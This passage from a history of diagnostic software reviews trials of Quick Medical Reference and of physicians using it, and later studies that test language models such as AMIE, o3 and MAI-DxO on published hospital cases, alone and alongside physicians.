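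The physician also had to decide which findings mattered. In the endocarditis example, someone has already picked four findings from everything known about the patient. A less experienced physician might have entered tiredness and loss of appetite, which do little to narrow the diagnosis, and left out the spleen because she had not felt for it. INTERNIST-1 also depended on the user's selection, but it asked about findings she had left out, which the Relationships function does not do. Even users who worked from printed case histories did not all enter the same findings, and they differed more over negative findings than positive ones.

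A gap in the knowledge base causes a different problem when the physician steers the program. Gaspar and Ebell found that QMR left rupture of the spleen out of the complications of infectious mononucleosis and gave the code for a pancreatic cancer under gout. They caught both errors because they already knew what to expect. Such errors do limited harm as long as the physician knows more than the program about the item, but she is most likely to look something up when she doesn't.

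Several groups tried to reduce the work of describing a patient in the program's vocabulary. Miller's bibliography lists papers from 1991 and 1992 on a speech interface for QMR, and others from 1993 and 1994 on connecting it to computerised patient records. Even a program that reads the record still needs someone to identify which findings in it matter.

### Three half-days, and then a price

The American College of Physicians, the professional body for American internists, invited Myers, who had been its president in the 1970s, and the team to demonstrate QMR at its annual meeting. The sessions were popular enough that the team could later give away copies of the program, which nobody had yet thought of selling. Physicians had to register for a tutorial of three half-days to get a copy.

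The team learned from the tutorials that an hour's lecture with a demonstration was not enough to teach QMR, even to very capable clinicians. They had to type in entries themselves, on problems that mattered to them, with an experienced user beside them. Miller says that those who did not learn this way never became contented long-term users. The physicians in the Stanford survey had cared only mildly about ease of learning, but they may not have imagined that training would take a day and a half.

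Research agencies pay for new ideas, but according to Miller they stop once a project has reached the stage of upkeep and gradual improvement. The project can then rely on its own university for support, distribute its program openly for small maintenance fees, or go to a company. QMR needed new funding, so it went to Masarie's new company in 1990. A year or two later First Databank, a subsidiary of the Hearst Corporation, bought the firm and with it the licence to market QMR. The University of Pittsburgh kept the rights to the knowledge base and the programs.

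By the mid-1990s, a buyer paid $495 and got three diskettes and a 229-page manual with exercises. Even a good manual could not alert a physician, as she worked, to another function that would have answered her question. Miller hypothesizes that sales eventually faltered because the training that came with the product did not adapt physicians to what the program could do, so they stopped using it.

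Gaspar and Ebell's experience suggests a different reason. They found the program easy to install, relatively simple to use and well designed, but had few occasions to use it over several weeks of testing. In 14 years of practice, the reviewer had never seen most of the diseases on its lists. The program covered only adults, and it left out some common conditions of the skin, the joints and muscles, and the female reproductive system. They rated it "marginal to good" and doubted that family physicians would find it worth the money.

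Miller could reply that the reviewers illustrate his point. A physician who sees QMR as a tool for rare diagnoses will seldom open it, while one who has learned to ask it about the complications of diabetes has a use for it every day. This is possible, but he does not report how many of the physicians who took the tutorial were still using QMR a year later, or how they compared with ordinary buyers. That comparison would also have been hard to interpret, because people who give up three half-days of a conference to learn a program are already keen on it.

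The two explanations may hold for different customers. The Pittsburgh group had built the knowledge base for internists, who see more of the diseases in it, and the people the group had trained were also internists. A family doctor who mostly treated sore throats and bad backs had less to gain from QMR, however well she knew its functions. When Miller published his history in 2010, the program was no longer on sale.

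## Trials of Quick Medical Reference and of physicians using it

A physician may like a diagnostic program, or pay $495 for it, without diagnosing any better. During the 1990s several groups of researchers tested QMR. Some entered a case and compared the list of diseases QMR returned with the known diagnosis. Others gave QMR to physicians and checked the physicians' final diagnoses. The argument for a program that the physician steers depends on how well physicians diagnose with it, but much of the evidence concerns only QMR's list.

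### Scoring the list

*Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) compared QMR with three other programs for internal medicine, DXplain, Iliad and Meditel. Ten expert clinicians summarized 105 difficult cases of real patients. The researchers entered each case into each program, using that program's vocabulary, and got a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The experts also made their own list for each patient.

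Depending on the program, the list contained the correct diagnosis in 52 to 71 per cent of the cases. On average, only 19 to 37 per cent of the diagnoses on a list were relevant, and the programs suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses that the experts had thought reasonable. No program came first on every measure.

But each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but agreed were relevant. This result is the closest to what Myers had hoped for, since he had wanted to help doctors who overlook a disease they know about. A relevant diagnosis is only one worth considering, though, and the patient may well have had a disease that the experts had already listed.

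Physicians at Foothills Hospital in Calgary gave QMR a harder and more realistic task. They tested how often the right diagnosis would be among QMR's top five if it had only the information an internist has when a patient is first referred. From 1,144 consecutive admissions to a teaching unit, they found 154 patients who had come in with an undiagnosed illness and later received a firm diagnosis. Two physicians took the clinical information from the charts and removed the admitting doctors' impressions. Two others, who knew QMR but were not experts in it, independently entered the findings without knowing the final diagnosis.

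One user got the right diagnosis into QMR's top five in 62 cases (40 per cent) and the other in 56 (36 per cent). The Calgary team chose five because they thought a clinician could practically investigate that many. Some of the lists had more than 150 entries. QMR ranked the right diagnosis first in 23 per cent of the cases and listed it somewhere in 65 per cent. In 17 cases the patient's disease was missing from the knowledge base, and without those cases the top-five rates rise to 45 and 41 per cent. QMR had done about as well in the 1994 comparison, with the right diagnosis in its top five in 35 per cent of the cases.

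QMR's performance varied widely across the Calgary physicians' cases. A 75-year-old man had a soft mass on his chest wall, a cough, a fever and shadows on his X-ray, and QMR ranked his rare bacterial infection, actinomycosis, first. A 42-year-old woman had nausea, aches, fever and pain low in the abdomen, which fit a great many diseases. QMR listed more than 200 and ranked her illness, an abscess of the ovary and fallopian tube, 156th. A man with long-standing diabetes had had arthritis and fever for three days and was becoming less alert. QMR listed 85 possibilities, all wrong. He had a staphylococcal infection of the blood and a joint, and the Calgary physicians thought a clinician would immediately have recognised the signs of an infection throughout the body.

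This fits Blois's view that computers are less useful while a patient could still have almost anything. So does an earlier study in which Caratozzolo entered all the final information from 27 of the *New England Journal*'s clinicopathological conferences, and QMR listed the correct diagnosis in its top five in 93 per cent of them. The Calgary team attributed the difference to the amount of information, and pointed out that clinicians want help early and are unlikely to consult a computer once the diagnosis is clear. INTERNIST-1's makers had also tested it on cases from these conferences in 1982, so its results were probably inflated for the same reason.

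### What a score for the list leaves out

In all three studies, the researchers used QMR as a Greek Oracle program. They entered the findings and scored the list of diagnoses QMR returned, although its makers had built most of the program for physicians who would work with that list.

In the Calgary study, for example, nobody could look at the woman with the abscess and decide which of her symptoms to search on. Nor did anyone use QMR to test a diagnosis they already suspected, although by then the program could mark which findings fit a disease and which did not. The Calgary team said further studies would have to find out whether this kind of back-and-forth made QMR more effective.

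A score for the list can therefore be too low, if a physician would have seen at once which suggestions were absurd, or too high, if the correct disease is so far down the list that she would never reach it. The definition of a correct answer also varies. Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996) used seven scores on the same 105 cases in *Relationships among performance scores of four diagnostic decision support systems*. One recorded whether the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere on the list, and another whether it appeared in the top ten.

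Berner's group concluded in 1994 that the programs suited physicians who could use the relevant information and ignore the rest. Whether physicians can do that is the main question about a tool that its user steers. The study could not answer it because no physicians used the programs in it.

### Miller's objection

In his 1996 editorial *Evaluating Evaluations of Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller argued that evaluation should be an ongoing, planned process rather than one event or a few episodes, because software and medical practice both change quickly. His test from the same year compares the user plus the system with the unaided user. He later explained in his history that he chose this comparison because clinicians, "not systems or evaluators", discover diagnostic problems and try to solve them.

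An example shows why he was right about the main point. Suppose a physician can diagnose 60 of 100 difficult cases and a program can diagnose 40. If the program's 40 are all among her 60, it won't help her diagnose any more. If 20 of them are cases she would have missed, she could reach 80, provided she recognises the right answer when she sees it. The program's score is 40 either way. A program with a higher score could even be less useful than one with a lower score, if it succeeded only on the cases that physicians find easy.

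But how well the program performs alone still limits what a physician can gain from it. QMR cannot remind her of a disease that it doesn't list, and in Calgary it left out the right one in about a third of the cases. Testing the program alone also shows developers what to repair. The Pittsburgh group tested its own program this way on about 2,000 cases over two decades, and reran its set of typical cases every two or three years to check that changes to the knowledge base had done no damage.

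Miller's complaint is best read as an objection to stopping after this kind of testing, not to the testing itself. In an editorial on evaluation, Miller (2002) urged evaluators to look first for a reliable outside standard of correctness, and gave published clinicopathological conferences as an example. His history borrows the terms *in vitro* and *in vivo* from biology. An *in vitro* study uses artificial cases, an artificial setting, or both, and he thinks it should come first because an untested program could harm patients. In an *in vivo* study, clinicians use a mature program in actual care. Miller thinks only this kind of study can show whether the program is too clumsy for a busy doctor or its advice isn't worth the time.

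Miller had an obvious reason to ask for a different test, since his own program had scored modestly, but his test is demanding. To pass it, a program must add something to what someone with medical training already thinks, so repeating her own list back to her is not enough. The test is also vague about what counts as better, which might mean a correct diagnosis, a fuller list or a quicker answer. Seven years after the editorial, Berner wrote that researchers still disagreed about how to put the test into practice.

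### Physicians before and after consulting the program

Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999) came closest to Miller's comparison in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*. They recruited 216 people at three American universities that had not helped develop the programs. A third were general internists on the faculty, a third senior residents (doctors in specialist training), and a third fourth-year medical students. Half used QMR and half used Iliad. After training, each worked through 9 of 36 difficult cases based on real patients. They wrote an ordered list of possible diagnoses unaided, then another after consulting the program.

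The correct diagnosis was on 39.5 per cent of the lists before the consultation and 45.4 per cent afterwards. This net gain of about six points is the result of larger changes in both directions. Friedman and colleagues lost one person's data, and their published counts divide the remaining 1,935 consultations as follows.

| Was the correct diagnosis on the person's list? | Consultations | Share |
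|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 647 | 33.4% |
| Only after | 232 | 12.0% |
| Only before | 117 | 6.0% |
| Neither time | 939 | 48.5% |

People whose list of diagnoses lacked the right one before the consultation added it about one time in five, while those who had already listed it dropped it about one time in seven. Judged by the lists, two consultations helped for every one that did harm. In nearly half of all consultations, the right diagnosis was missing both before and after.

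QMR helped more than Iliad did. Friedman and colleagues also gave each list a quality score and measured the improvement as an effect size, which is the change in the average score divided by the spread of the scores. The effect size was 0.45 for QMR and 0.20 for Iliad. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Iliad described 920 diseases and QMR only 623, so a larger knowledge base did not by itself make a program more helpful.

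The trial had no group that reconsidered the cases without a program. People may improve just by rereading a difficult case, and in this design that improvement would be counted as an effect of the program. Users of both QMR and Iliad got a second look at their cases, so if the second look explained everything, the two groups should have gained about equally. They did not, but the second look may still account for some of the gain in both groups, or for some of the losses.

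Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs (1999), in *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance*, examined how QMR improved physicians' diagnoses. They gave QMR to a national sample of 67 internists, 35 family physicians and 6 other physicians, along with three groups of eight written cases. The groups differed in difficulty and in how good QMR's information was likely to be, judging by its performance in a previous study. The physicians did better on the easier cases and on those where QMR could give better information. They were more likely to choose the correct diagnosis when QMR displayed it, even if it also showed irrelevant suggestions.

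Berner and colleagues took this to mean that QMR worked as a prompt, reminding physicians of diseases they knew about. That reading is reasonable, and it would resolve the doubt left from 1994 about whether physicians can pick out the useful suggestions. But every physician in this study used QMR, so the study could not show how well they would have done without it. The cases QMR does well on may also be the ones whose findings point most clearly to the disease, and physicians might get those right without any program.

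### How much depended on the user

A user has to describe the patient to QMR before it can give prompts. Bankowitz, Blumenfeld and Miller (1987), in *User Variability in Abstracting and Entering Printed Case Histories*, studied how users differ in what they enter from the same printed case. Such differences can have little effect on the answer. In Calgary, the two physicians who entered the same 154 cases had success rates only four percentage points apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, both worked with internists on the same hospital team, and both worked from information that someone else had already taken from the chart.

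The later study by Berner, Maisiak and colleagues (2003), *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses displayed*, is more troubling. Seventy internal medicine residents had two to four hours of training and then two months of online access to QMR. Each diagnosed four difficult written cases, first alone and then using QMR in any way they liked. The researchers had chosen cases whose correct diagnosis would appear in QMR's top 20 if the program was used as well as possible. They saved the last screen each resident viewed, to compare what QMR had displayed with what the resident decided. Eight screens were lost, leaving 272 results.

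Residents who were already considering the correct diagnosis were more likely to get QMR to list it among its first ten. One likely reason is that a resident who suspects a disease enters the findings that bear on it, while one who suspects something else leaves them out. The choice of cases may also explain some of the pattern, since a case with clear clues is easier for both the resident and the program.

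Berner and colleagues also described the residents as strongly anchored to their first diagnoses, which they tended to keep after consulting QMR. When they did change their lists, the change was related to whether the correct diagnosis was in QMR's top ten. Both results are a problem for a program that relies on its user's guidance, because the user had often already made up her mind, and the findings she chose to enter influenced whether the program could change it.

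Physicians must also know when to consult the program, and a doctor who is confident in a wrong diagnosis has no reason to open QMR. Researchers compared the confidence of faculty physicians, residents and students in their diagnoses with whether the diagnoses were right, and found that the two agreed only mildly. In the cases where confidence and correctness did not match, residents were overconfident 41 per cent of the time, faculty 36 per cent and students 25 per cent.

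In Friedman's trial the students gained more than the residents and the faculty, though the statistical evidence for the difference was weak (P = 0.048). *Evidence-based decision support for pediatric rheumatology reduces diagnostic errors*, a later study of a different program, gives some support for this pattern. Twenty-six clinicians diagnosed eight cases each, with and without a program for children's joint and immune diseases, and the junior ones benefited more. This makes sense, because an experienced physician already knows many of the diseases that a program could suggest. But Miller had justified the change of design for a capable clinician who keeps most of her abilities in a hard case, and she seems to have needed QMR less than a student did.

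If people cling to their first idea, it may help to offer suggestions before they have one. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* reports a randomised trial of this approach with 297 general practitioners and nine simulated patients. One group received a list of possible diagnoses after reading the opening information and before asking anything further. Another group gave a diagnosis first, then saw which other diseases they could not yet rule out. A control group had no support, so the comparison is cleaner than Friedman's.

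The early list raised accuracy by 6 percentage points. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.31 times those in the control group (95 per cent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). The late list had no significant effect (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.88 to 1.37). The late version is much like what Pople had wanted from CADUCEUS, where the physician states a view and the program criticises it. The trial doesn't prove that this approach fails, because the interval for the late list includes a benefit as large as the one found for the early list. Still, the list that helped was the one the program gave first, without the doctors asking for it.

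### Friedman's theorem and the ward

Ten years after his trial, Friedman restated Miller's principle as a theorem in *A "Fundamental Theorem" of Biomedical Informatics* (2009). The theorem is that a person working with an information resource should do better than the same person without it. It is closer to a standard that a program may or may not meet than to a mathematical theorem, since nobody can prove in advance that it holds for a particular program.

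QMR satisfied the theorem on average in Friedman's own trial, assuming that a second look at the case did not produce most of the gain. It did not do so in every case, because some people dropped a correct diagnosis after consulting the program. The other trials of QMR bear on the theorem only indirectly, because the 1994 comparison and the Calgary study had no physicians acting as users, and Berner's 1999 study had no unaided diagnoses for comparison.

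The participants in these trials also worked from written cases rather than with patients. Someone else had already collected the findings, and the participants had time set aside to use the program. The closest trial to Miller's *in vivo* test came from Pittsburgh itself. In *A Computer-Assisted Medical Diagnostic Consultation Service*, Bankowitz and colleagues (1989) set up a prototype service for hospital patients and evaluated it prospectively, following cases as they arose. A companion paper studied how the service affected the way junior hospital doctors approached diagnosis.

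A consultation service is a much more realistic setting than a written case, but it differs from a program on a physician's own desk. The team that offered the service included Miller and others who had worked on QMR, so it came with expertise that an ordinary buyer lacked. For the ward doctor, it was also rather like the old Greek Oracle design, since she presented a patient and got back a diagnostic opinion. Success there would be better evidence for QMR in expert hands than for the idea that every physician should direct it herself.

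Good trial results would not have been enough to bring QMR into general use either. Miller had warned in his 1994 review, in a passage quoted by AHRQ, that proof of a program's performance would not by itself persuade ordinary physicians. He thought social, cultural and financial factors mattered as much as the technology.

### The textbook

Wolfram (1995), in *An Appraisal of INTERNIST-I*, judged that QMR's best near-term use was as an electronic textbook. Much of the trial evidence supports this. A physician who looks up the causes of a large spleen depends much less on how well she has described the patient than one who asks the program for a diagnosis, and she gets a list of 200 diseases only if she asks a question that broad.

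But the trials did not test QMR as a textbook. Friedman's participants and Berner's residents could use its reference displays, but the researchers scored only the final diagnoses. A test of Wolfram's judgement would have given one group QMR and another an ordinary textbook, with the same cases and the same amount of time.

The study in children's rheumatology is weak evidence for the opposite. Its clinicians could use textbooks, articles and web searches during the unaided round, yet in 28 per cent of the tests their lists included neither the correct diagnosis nor its general category. After they used the program, the figure was 15 per cent. This study also lacked a comparison group that tried again without the program, and it covered one narrow specialty. But the clinicians already had reference sources, and their answers improved after they used a program that worked from the patient's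 findings.

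## Language models tested alone on published hospital cases

QMR was off the market by 2010, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* went on publishing the Massachusetts General Hospital cases that Miller and colleagues had used to test INTERNIST-1. When large language models became widely available, researchers soon tried them on the same series. A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous quantity of text to predict how a passage will continue, which also lets it answer questions. It has no disease profiles and no knowledge base that a physician could open and correct. INTERNIST-1 users had to translate every finding into the program's fixed vocabulary, but the user of a language model can paste in the case as the hospital wrote it.

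Some researchers give the model the whole case at once and score the list of diagnoses it returns. Others give it only a few lines about the patient and make it ask for the rest, which is closer to what INTERNIST-1 did after the user typed GO.

### The whole case at once

*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested AMIE, a Google language model with extra training on medical material, on 302 cases that the journal published between 2013 and 2023. For each case, AMIE received the report's account of the patient's illness, about 1,000 words, without the discussant's reasoning or the final diagnosis. It was asked for the ten most likely diagnoses, and a specialist in the relevant field then judged each list.

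AMIE listed the correct diagnosis in 59 per cent of the cases and put it first in 29 per cent. Twenty American internists wrote lists for the same cases without reference works. They could see the images and tables, which AMIE could not, but they listed the correct diagnosis in 34 per cent of the cases and put it first in 16 per cent.

Other groups had already tried general-purpose models on the cases. Tenner, Cottone and colleagues (2024) gave 40 of them to GPT-3.5 in *Harnessing the open access version of ChatGPT for enhanced clinical opinions*, and Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues (2024) gave 75 to GPT-4 in *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid*. The highest scores are in *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases*, where Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) tested several models on 377 cases from 2015 to early 2025 and OpenAI's o3 did best.

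| Study | Model | Cases | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenner and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 40 | 27.5% | 42.5% (anywhere) |
| Ríos-Hoyo and colleagues | GPT-4 | 75 | 22% | 42% (top three) |
| McDuff and colleagues | AMIE | 302 | 29% | 59% (top ten) |
| Buckley and colleagues | o3 | 377 | 60% | 84% (top ten) |

The studies used different cases, graders and list lengths, so the table shows progress only roughly. Results also differ between models tested on the same cases. In Buckley's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed the correct diagnosis among its top ten in 78 per cent of cases, Claude 4.0 Sonnet in 69 per cent and the open model Llama 3.1 in 58 per cent.

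INTERNIST-1's 58 per cent in 1982 was the share of diseases that it concluded or ranked first, in cases that its makers had screened for diseases it knew. The nearest equivalent for o3 is the 60 per cent of cases in which it ranked the correct diagnosis first. Nobody had screened those cases in this way, so o3 did much better than the two percentages suggest.

The physicians in these studies were also a weaker comparison group. INTERNIST-1 was compared with the patients' own clinicians and with the invited discussants, whereas McDuff's internists were generalists reading cases from neurology, paediatrics and psychiatry as well as their own field. Buckley and colleagues recruited no physicians for their accuracy comparison. They used the scores of 20 internists from an earlier study of 302 cases, evidently McDuff's group after it had searched the internet. Those internists ranked the correct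 diagnosis first 24 per cent of the time, but their cases were partly different from the ones given to the models.

Buckley and colleagues compared a model with the discussants on the quality of their writing. Their system, CaBot, uses o3 to search the medical literature and write a discussion in the style of the journal. Five physicians read CaBot's discussions beside the published ones without being told which was which. They identified the source correctly in only 16 of 62 comparisons and rated CaBot's discussions more highly. The researchers had tuned CaBot to imitate the style, so this result mainly reflects how convincing the text was. Physicians therefore can't rely on the quality of the prose to reveal bad reasoning.

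Asking a model the same question again may not show a physician that its answer is wrong. In *Performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet Compared to Human Readers*, Litwin and Parente (2026) gave the model, which is now old, 20 of the journal's multiple-choice case challenges and repeated each question. Claude was right every time in nine cases and wrong every time in ten. It also did better on the cases that more of the journal's readers had solved, where a physician needs it less.

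### Findings only on request

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) uses 304 of the journal's cases to test how well a model gathers information as well as how well it diagnoses. The model starts with two or three sentences about the patient, with details such as age and main complaint. It can then ask about the history and examination, order tests by name, or commit to a single diagnosis. A second language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case and releases a finding only when the first model asks for it specifically, so it refuses a request for "blood work".

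When a model asked for something that the journal had not printed, the Gatekeeper at first replied that it was not available, as INTERNIST-1's user had done. Nori and colleagues found that this reply gave the model a clue, because it showed that the question departed from the published workup. They changed the Gatekeeper to invent a plausible result that fitted the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, real and invented, and flagged eight as possible problems, but agreed that none had revealed the diagnosis.

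The invented results may make the cases more typical than they were, and this check would probably not detect that. The Gatekeeper is given the final diagnosis and generates the results expected for that disease, but real patients with a disease often lack some of its usual findings.

A third model graded the answers, counting an answer as correct if it would have led to largely the same treatment. The researchers also priced every test and charged $300 for each visit to a physician.

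| | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 general physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, with a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO, without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians worked on only the 56 newest cases, while the models worked on all 304. MAI-DxO is a set of instructions, here applied to o3, that makes one model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, one chooses tests that would separate them, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests of little value, and one checks the others for consistency. INTERNIST-1 also chose questions to separate its leading candidates and put costly tests last. But it had no step for challenging its own choice of problem, which was the fault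 Pople worried about.

In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, o3 settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital from the first round and asked him about sanitiser before ordering any tests. He admitted drinking it, and the panel reached the right diagnosis for $795.

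The physicians who scored 19.9 per cent were 17 primary care doctors and four hospital generalists, and they spent an average of 12 minutes on each case. The researchers barred them from search engines, language models and any other online medical information, partly because a search could have turned up the published answer. In practice, generalists would look things up and refer patients like these to a specialist.

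A peer-reviewed version of the study in *Science* has since relaxed this restriction. According to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026), MAI-DxO scored 83.2 per cent, against 36.1 per cent for physicians who could use references. Anews' *Microsoft ai outperforms doctors in medical diagnosis study* (2026) reports that the system scored 3.7 times as high as physicians without references, which puts those physicians at about 22 per cent. References therefore closed perhaps a quarter of the gap between the physicians and the system. On 325 emergency cases, also in simulation, the system scored 80.3 per cent and the physicians 46.8 per cent.

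*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) gave 32 newer models a similar test, in which they could request one item of information per turn. It scored them on the diagnosis, the treatment and their handling of alternative diagnoses. The models averaged 66.6 per cent on the diagnosis and 43.6 per cent on the alternatives, which was every model's lowest score. A physician who consults a program to find out what else a patient might have depends on its handling of alternatives.

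*KlinikeBench* (2026) reports tests of some of the strongest current models on 333 tasks. Claude Opus 5 got 90.7 per cent of the diagnoses right and GPT-6 Astra 87.4 per cent. But they passed only 29.4 and 24.3 per cent of the tasks when they also had to ask every essential question and take every necessary clinical action. The actions were the main difficulty, since Opus 5 completed all of them in 44.1 per cent of the tasks. Physicians might often fail such a strict standard too. Still, a right diagnosis is poor evidence that a program conducted the case well, and a Greek Oracle program has to both conduct the case and diagnose it correctly.

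### DXplain against GPT-4 and Gemini

These studies compared language models with physicians, but a physician could also use one of the older programs. DXplain, which was compared with QMR in 1994, still exists. Massachusetts General's Laboratory of Computer Science built it in the 1980s, and it now covers more than 2,680 diseases and 6,100 findings. Like QMR, it takes findings in a fixed vocabulary and returns a ranked list. Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, who work in the laboratory that makes DXplain, compared it with GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (2025).

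The researchers used 36 difficult cases that, as far as they could discover, had never been published. These are evidently the cases from Friedman's 1999 trial of QMR and Iliad. Each program could list 25 diagnoses, and the table gives the share of cases in which the list included the right one.

| | Without laboratory results | With laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| DXplain | 56% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 42% | 64% |
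| Gemini 1.5 | 39% | 58% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and with 36 cases only a very large difference could have been. The language models date from early 2024, so the study doesn't show how DXplain compares with a current one. It does show that a program of QMR's generation, with a maintained knowledge base, was at least competitive with the models that had made such programs look obsolete.

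Over all the versions of the test, DXplain listed the right disease in 27 of the 36 cases, and the two language models between them found six of the nine it missed. The three programs together covered 33 cases, but a physician would have had up to 75 suggestions to read. Some of DXplain's errors resemble INTERNIST-1's. In one case of aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, the patient had had chest pain for three weeks, and the knowledge base gave too much weight to this long history as evidence against the diagnosis. A physician can find and correct this kind of error.

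DXplain needed more help from people. Three physicians marked up each case, and two of the researchers, who did not know the diagnoses, translated the findings into the program's vocabulary. The physicians agreed on nearly everything when they listed all the findings. When they picked the findings relevant to the diagnosis, only about a fifth of those picked were chosen by all three, and half were chosen by just one. With laboratory results included, DXplain listed the right disease in 26 cases when it received all the findings, and in 23 when it received only those that at least two physicians thought relevant. A difference of three cases is too small to prove much, but it suggests that a program does better when the physician doesn't filter its information.

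GPT-4's score also depends on how researchers test it. Feldman and colleagues report that Rutledge, using the same 36 cases, found the right diagnosis in GPT-4's top six 61 per cent of the time. They consider this close to their own 64 per cent, but that figure counts a diagnosis anywhere in the top 25. In their test, GPT-4 had the right disease in its top five in only 36 per cent of cases. One extra place can hardly explain the difference between the two tests, so the wording of the request or the grading probably does. Friedman's participants, a third of them students, had listed the right disease unaided 39.5 per cent of the time. GPT-4 alone did about as well as they did in Feldman's test and far better in Rutledge's.

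### Puzzles with enough clues

McDuff and colleagues describe the journal's cases as "puzzles", with enough clues for a specialist to work out the diagnosis. Nobody has such a report when a patient first arrives. By the time it is written, the hospital's doctors have asked the useful questions and ordered the useful tests, and someone has arranged the results into a coherent account.

To measure how much the models depend on this work, Buckley and colleagues divided each case into the successive events of the patient's illness. After the first event, o3 listed the correct diagnosis in 27 per cent of the cases. By the fifth, that share had risen by 29 percentage points. QMR also did better on complete conference cases than on early hospital records in Calgary.

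Normal findings in a case are also informative. If a report mentions that the lymph nodes were not swollen, the reader can infer that someone thought to check them. When the researchers removed such findings, the models put the right diagnosis first in only 4 to 5 per cent fewer cases. When o3 was given only the images and tables, it put the right disease first in 19 per cent of cases, so its accuracy depends mostly on the written account.

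The step-by-step test doesn't give the model a finished account of the case, but it still uses patients whom the journal chose because they were hard and instructive. None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a trivial complaint, as Nori and colleagues point out, so the test could not measure how often a model finds a disease that isn't there. INTERNIST-1's evaluators could at least count the diseases it wrongly named in sick patients. False alarms matter as much as missed rare diseases in a program that general practitioners might use every day.

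A language model may also have seen the cases and their solutions in training, since they were published in a famous journal whose paywall may not have kept them out of the training data. The evidence so far suggests that memorization explains little of the scores. On the 56 cases that did not overlap with its training data, AMIE listed the right diagnosis slightly less often than on the full set (55 against 59 per cent) but put it first more often (35 against 29 per cent). Nori's models tended to do better on the newest 56 cases, most of which were published after the models' training ended. These checks apply only to the models tested. A model with newer training data may have seen every one of these cases, so testing it fairly requires new ones.

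Unpublished letters partly avoid both problems. In a later version of their study, Buckley and colleagues gave CaBot, now running on GPT-5.4, letters about 72 patients whose doctors had referred them to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American research programme for people with unexplained illnesses. The network had since diagnosed 26 of them, and CaBot named the specific disease or gene in 13 of those cases. Because the patients' own doctors had been unable to diagnose them, this may be the most impressive result of all, though it rests on 26 people and a genetic counsellor's judgement of each answer.

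### Records instead of patients

In April 2026 Brodeur and colleagues published a study in *Science* that included 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* reports that the researchers tested OpenAI's o1-preview at three stages: arrival, first contact with a physician, and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each stage the model had only the unedited records available to the doctors at the time.

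According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the model's diagnosis when patients arrived was right or nearly right in 67.1 per cent of cases, compared with 50.0 and 55.3 per cent for the two comparison physicians. Its lead was greatest at this stage, when the least information was available. This counts against Blois's view that computers are least useful early in a case. However, the study was small and used only text. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the model had written second opinions and had not made decisions about patients in real time.

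MIRA, a system from Dresden and Heidelberg, comes closer to managing a case. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that it takes the history, orders tests and writes a treatment plan inside a simulated hospital record. It correctly diagnosed 87.8 per cent of 311 real emergency cases, against 78.1 per cent for four experienced specialists working under the same conditions. The cases came from only eight disease categories, such as appendicitis and pneumonia, so the task was much narrower than the journal's.

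A second program played the patient and answered only from the medical record. Simply asking was therefore enough to get information that a doctor had once persuaded the patient to admit, but anything no doctor had thought to ask about was missing. Miller had argued against Mazoué that drawing out the patient's story is part of making the diagnosis, and in MIRA's test someone else had already done that part.

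## Physicians working with language-model consultants

Miller's test is whether a physician does better with a program than without it. Language models now often beat physicians on written cases, so researchers also have to test whether the physician and the model together do better than the model alone.

### Fifty physicians and GPT-4

For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues recruited in late 2023 26 fully trained American physicians and 24 residents, most of them internists. All could use their usual references, such as Google and the online reference work UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases.

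The cases came from the 105 that Berner's group used to test QMR in 1994. Nobody has released them publicly, so GPT-4 should not have been trained on them. For each case, the physician named three possible diagnoses, gave the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group the physician was in.

Physicians' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Every physician whose transcript survived had used the model, so the result is not explained by physicians ignoring it.

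Goh and colleagues then ran GPT-4 by itself on each case three times, using a prompt they had refined beforehand. Its median score was 92 per cent, and it scored an adjusted 16 points higher than the physicians with references alone (interval 2 to 30). The researchers had not expected this result. Physicians in the trial who had the same model would apparently have raised their scores more by pasting in the case with a good prompt than by anything else they did.

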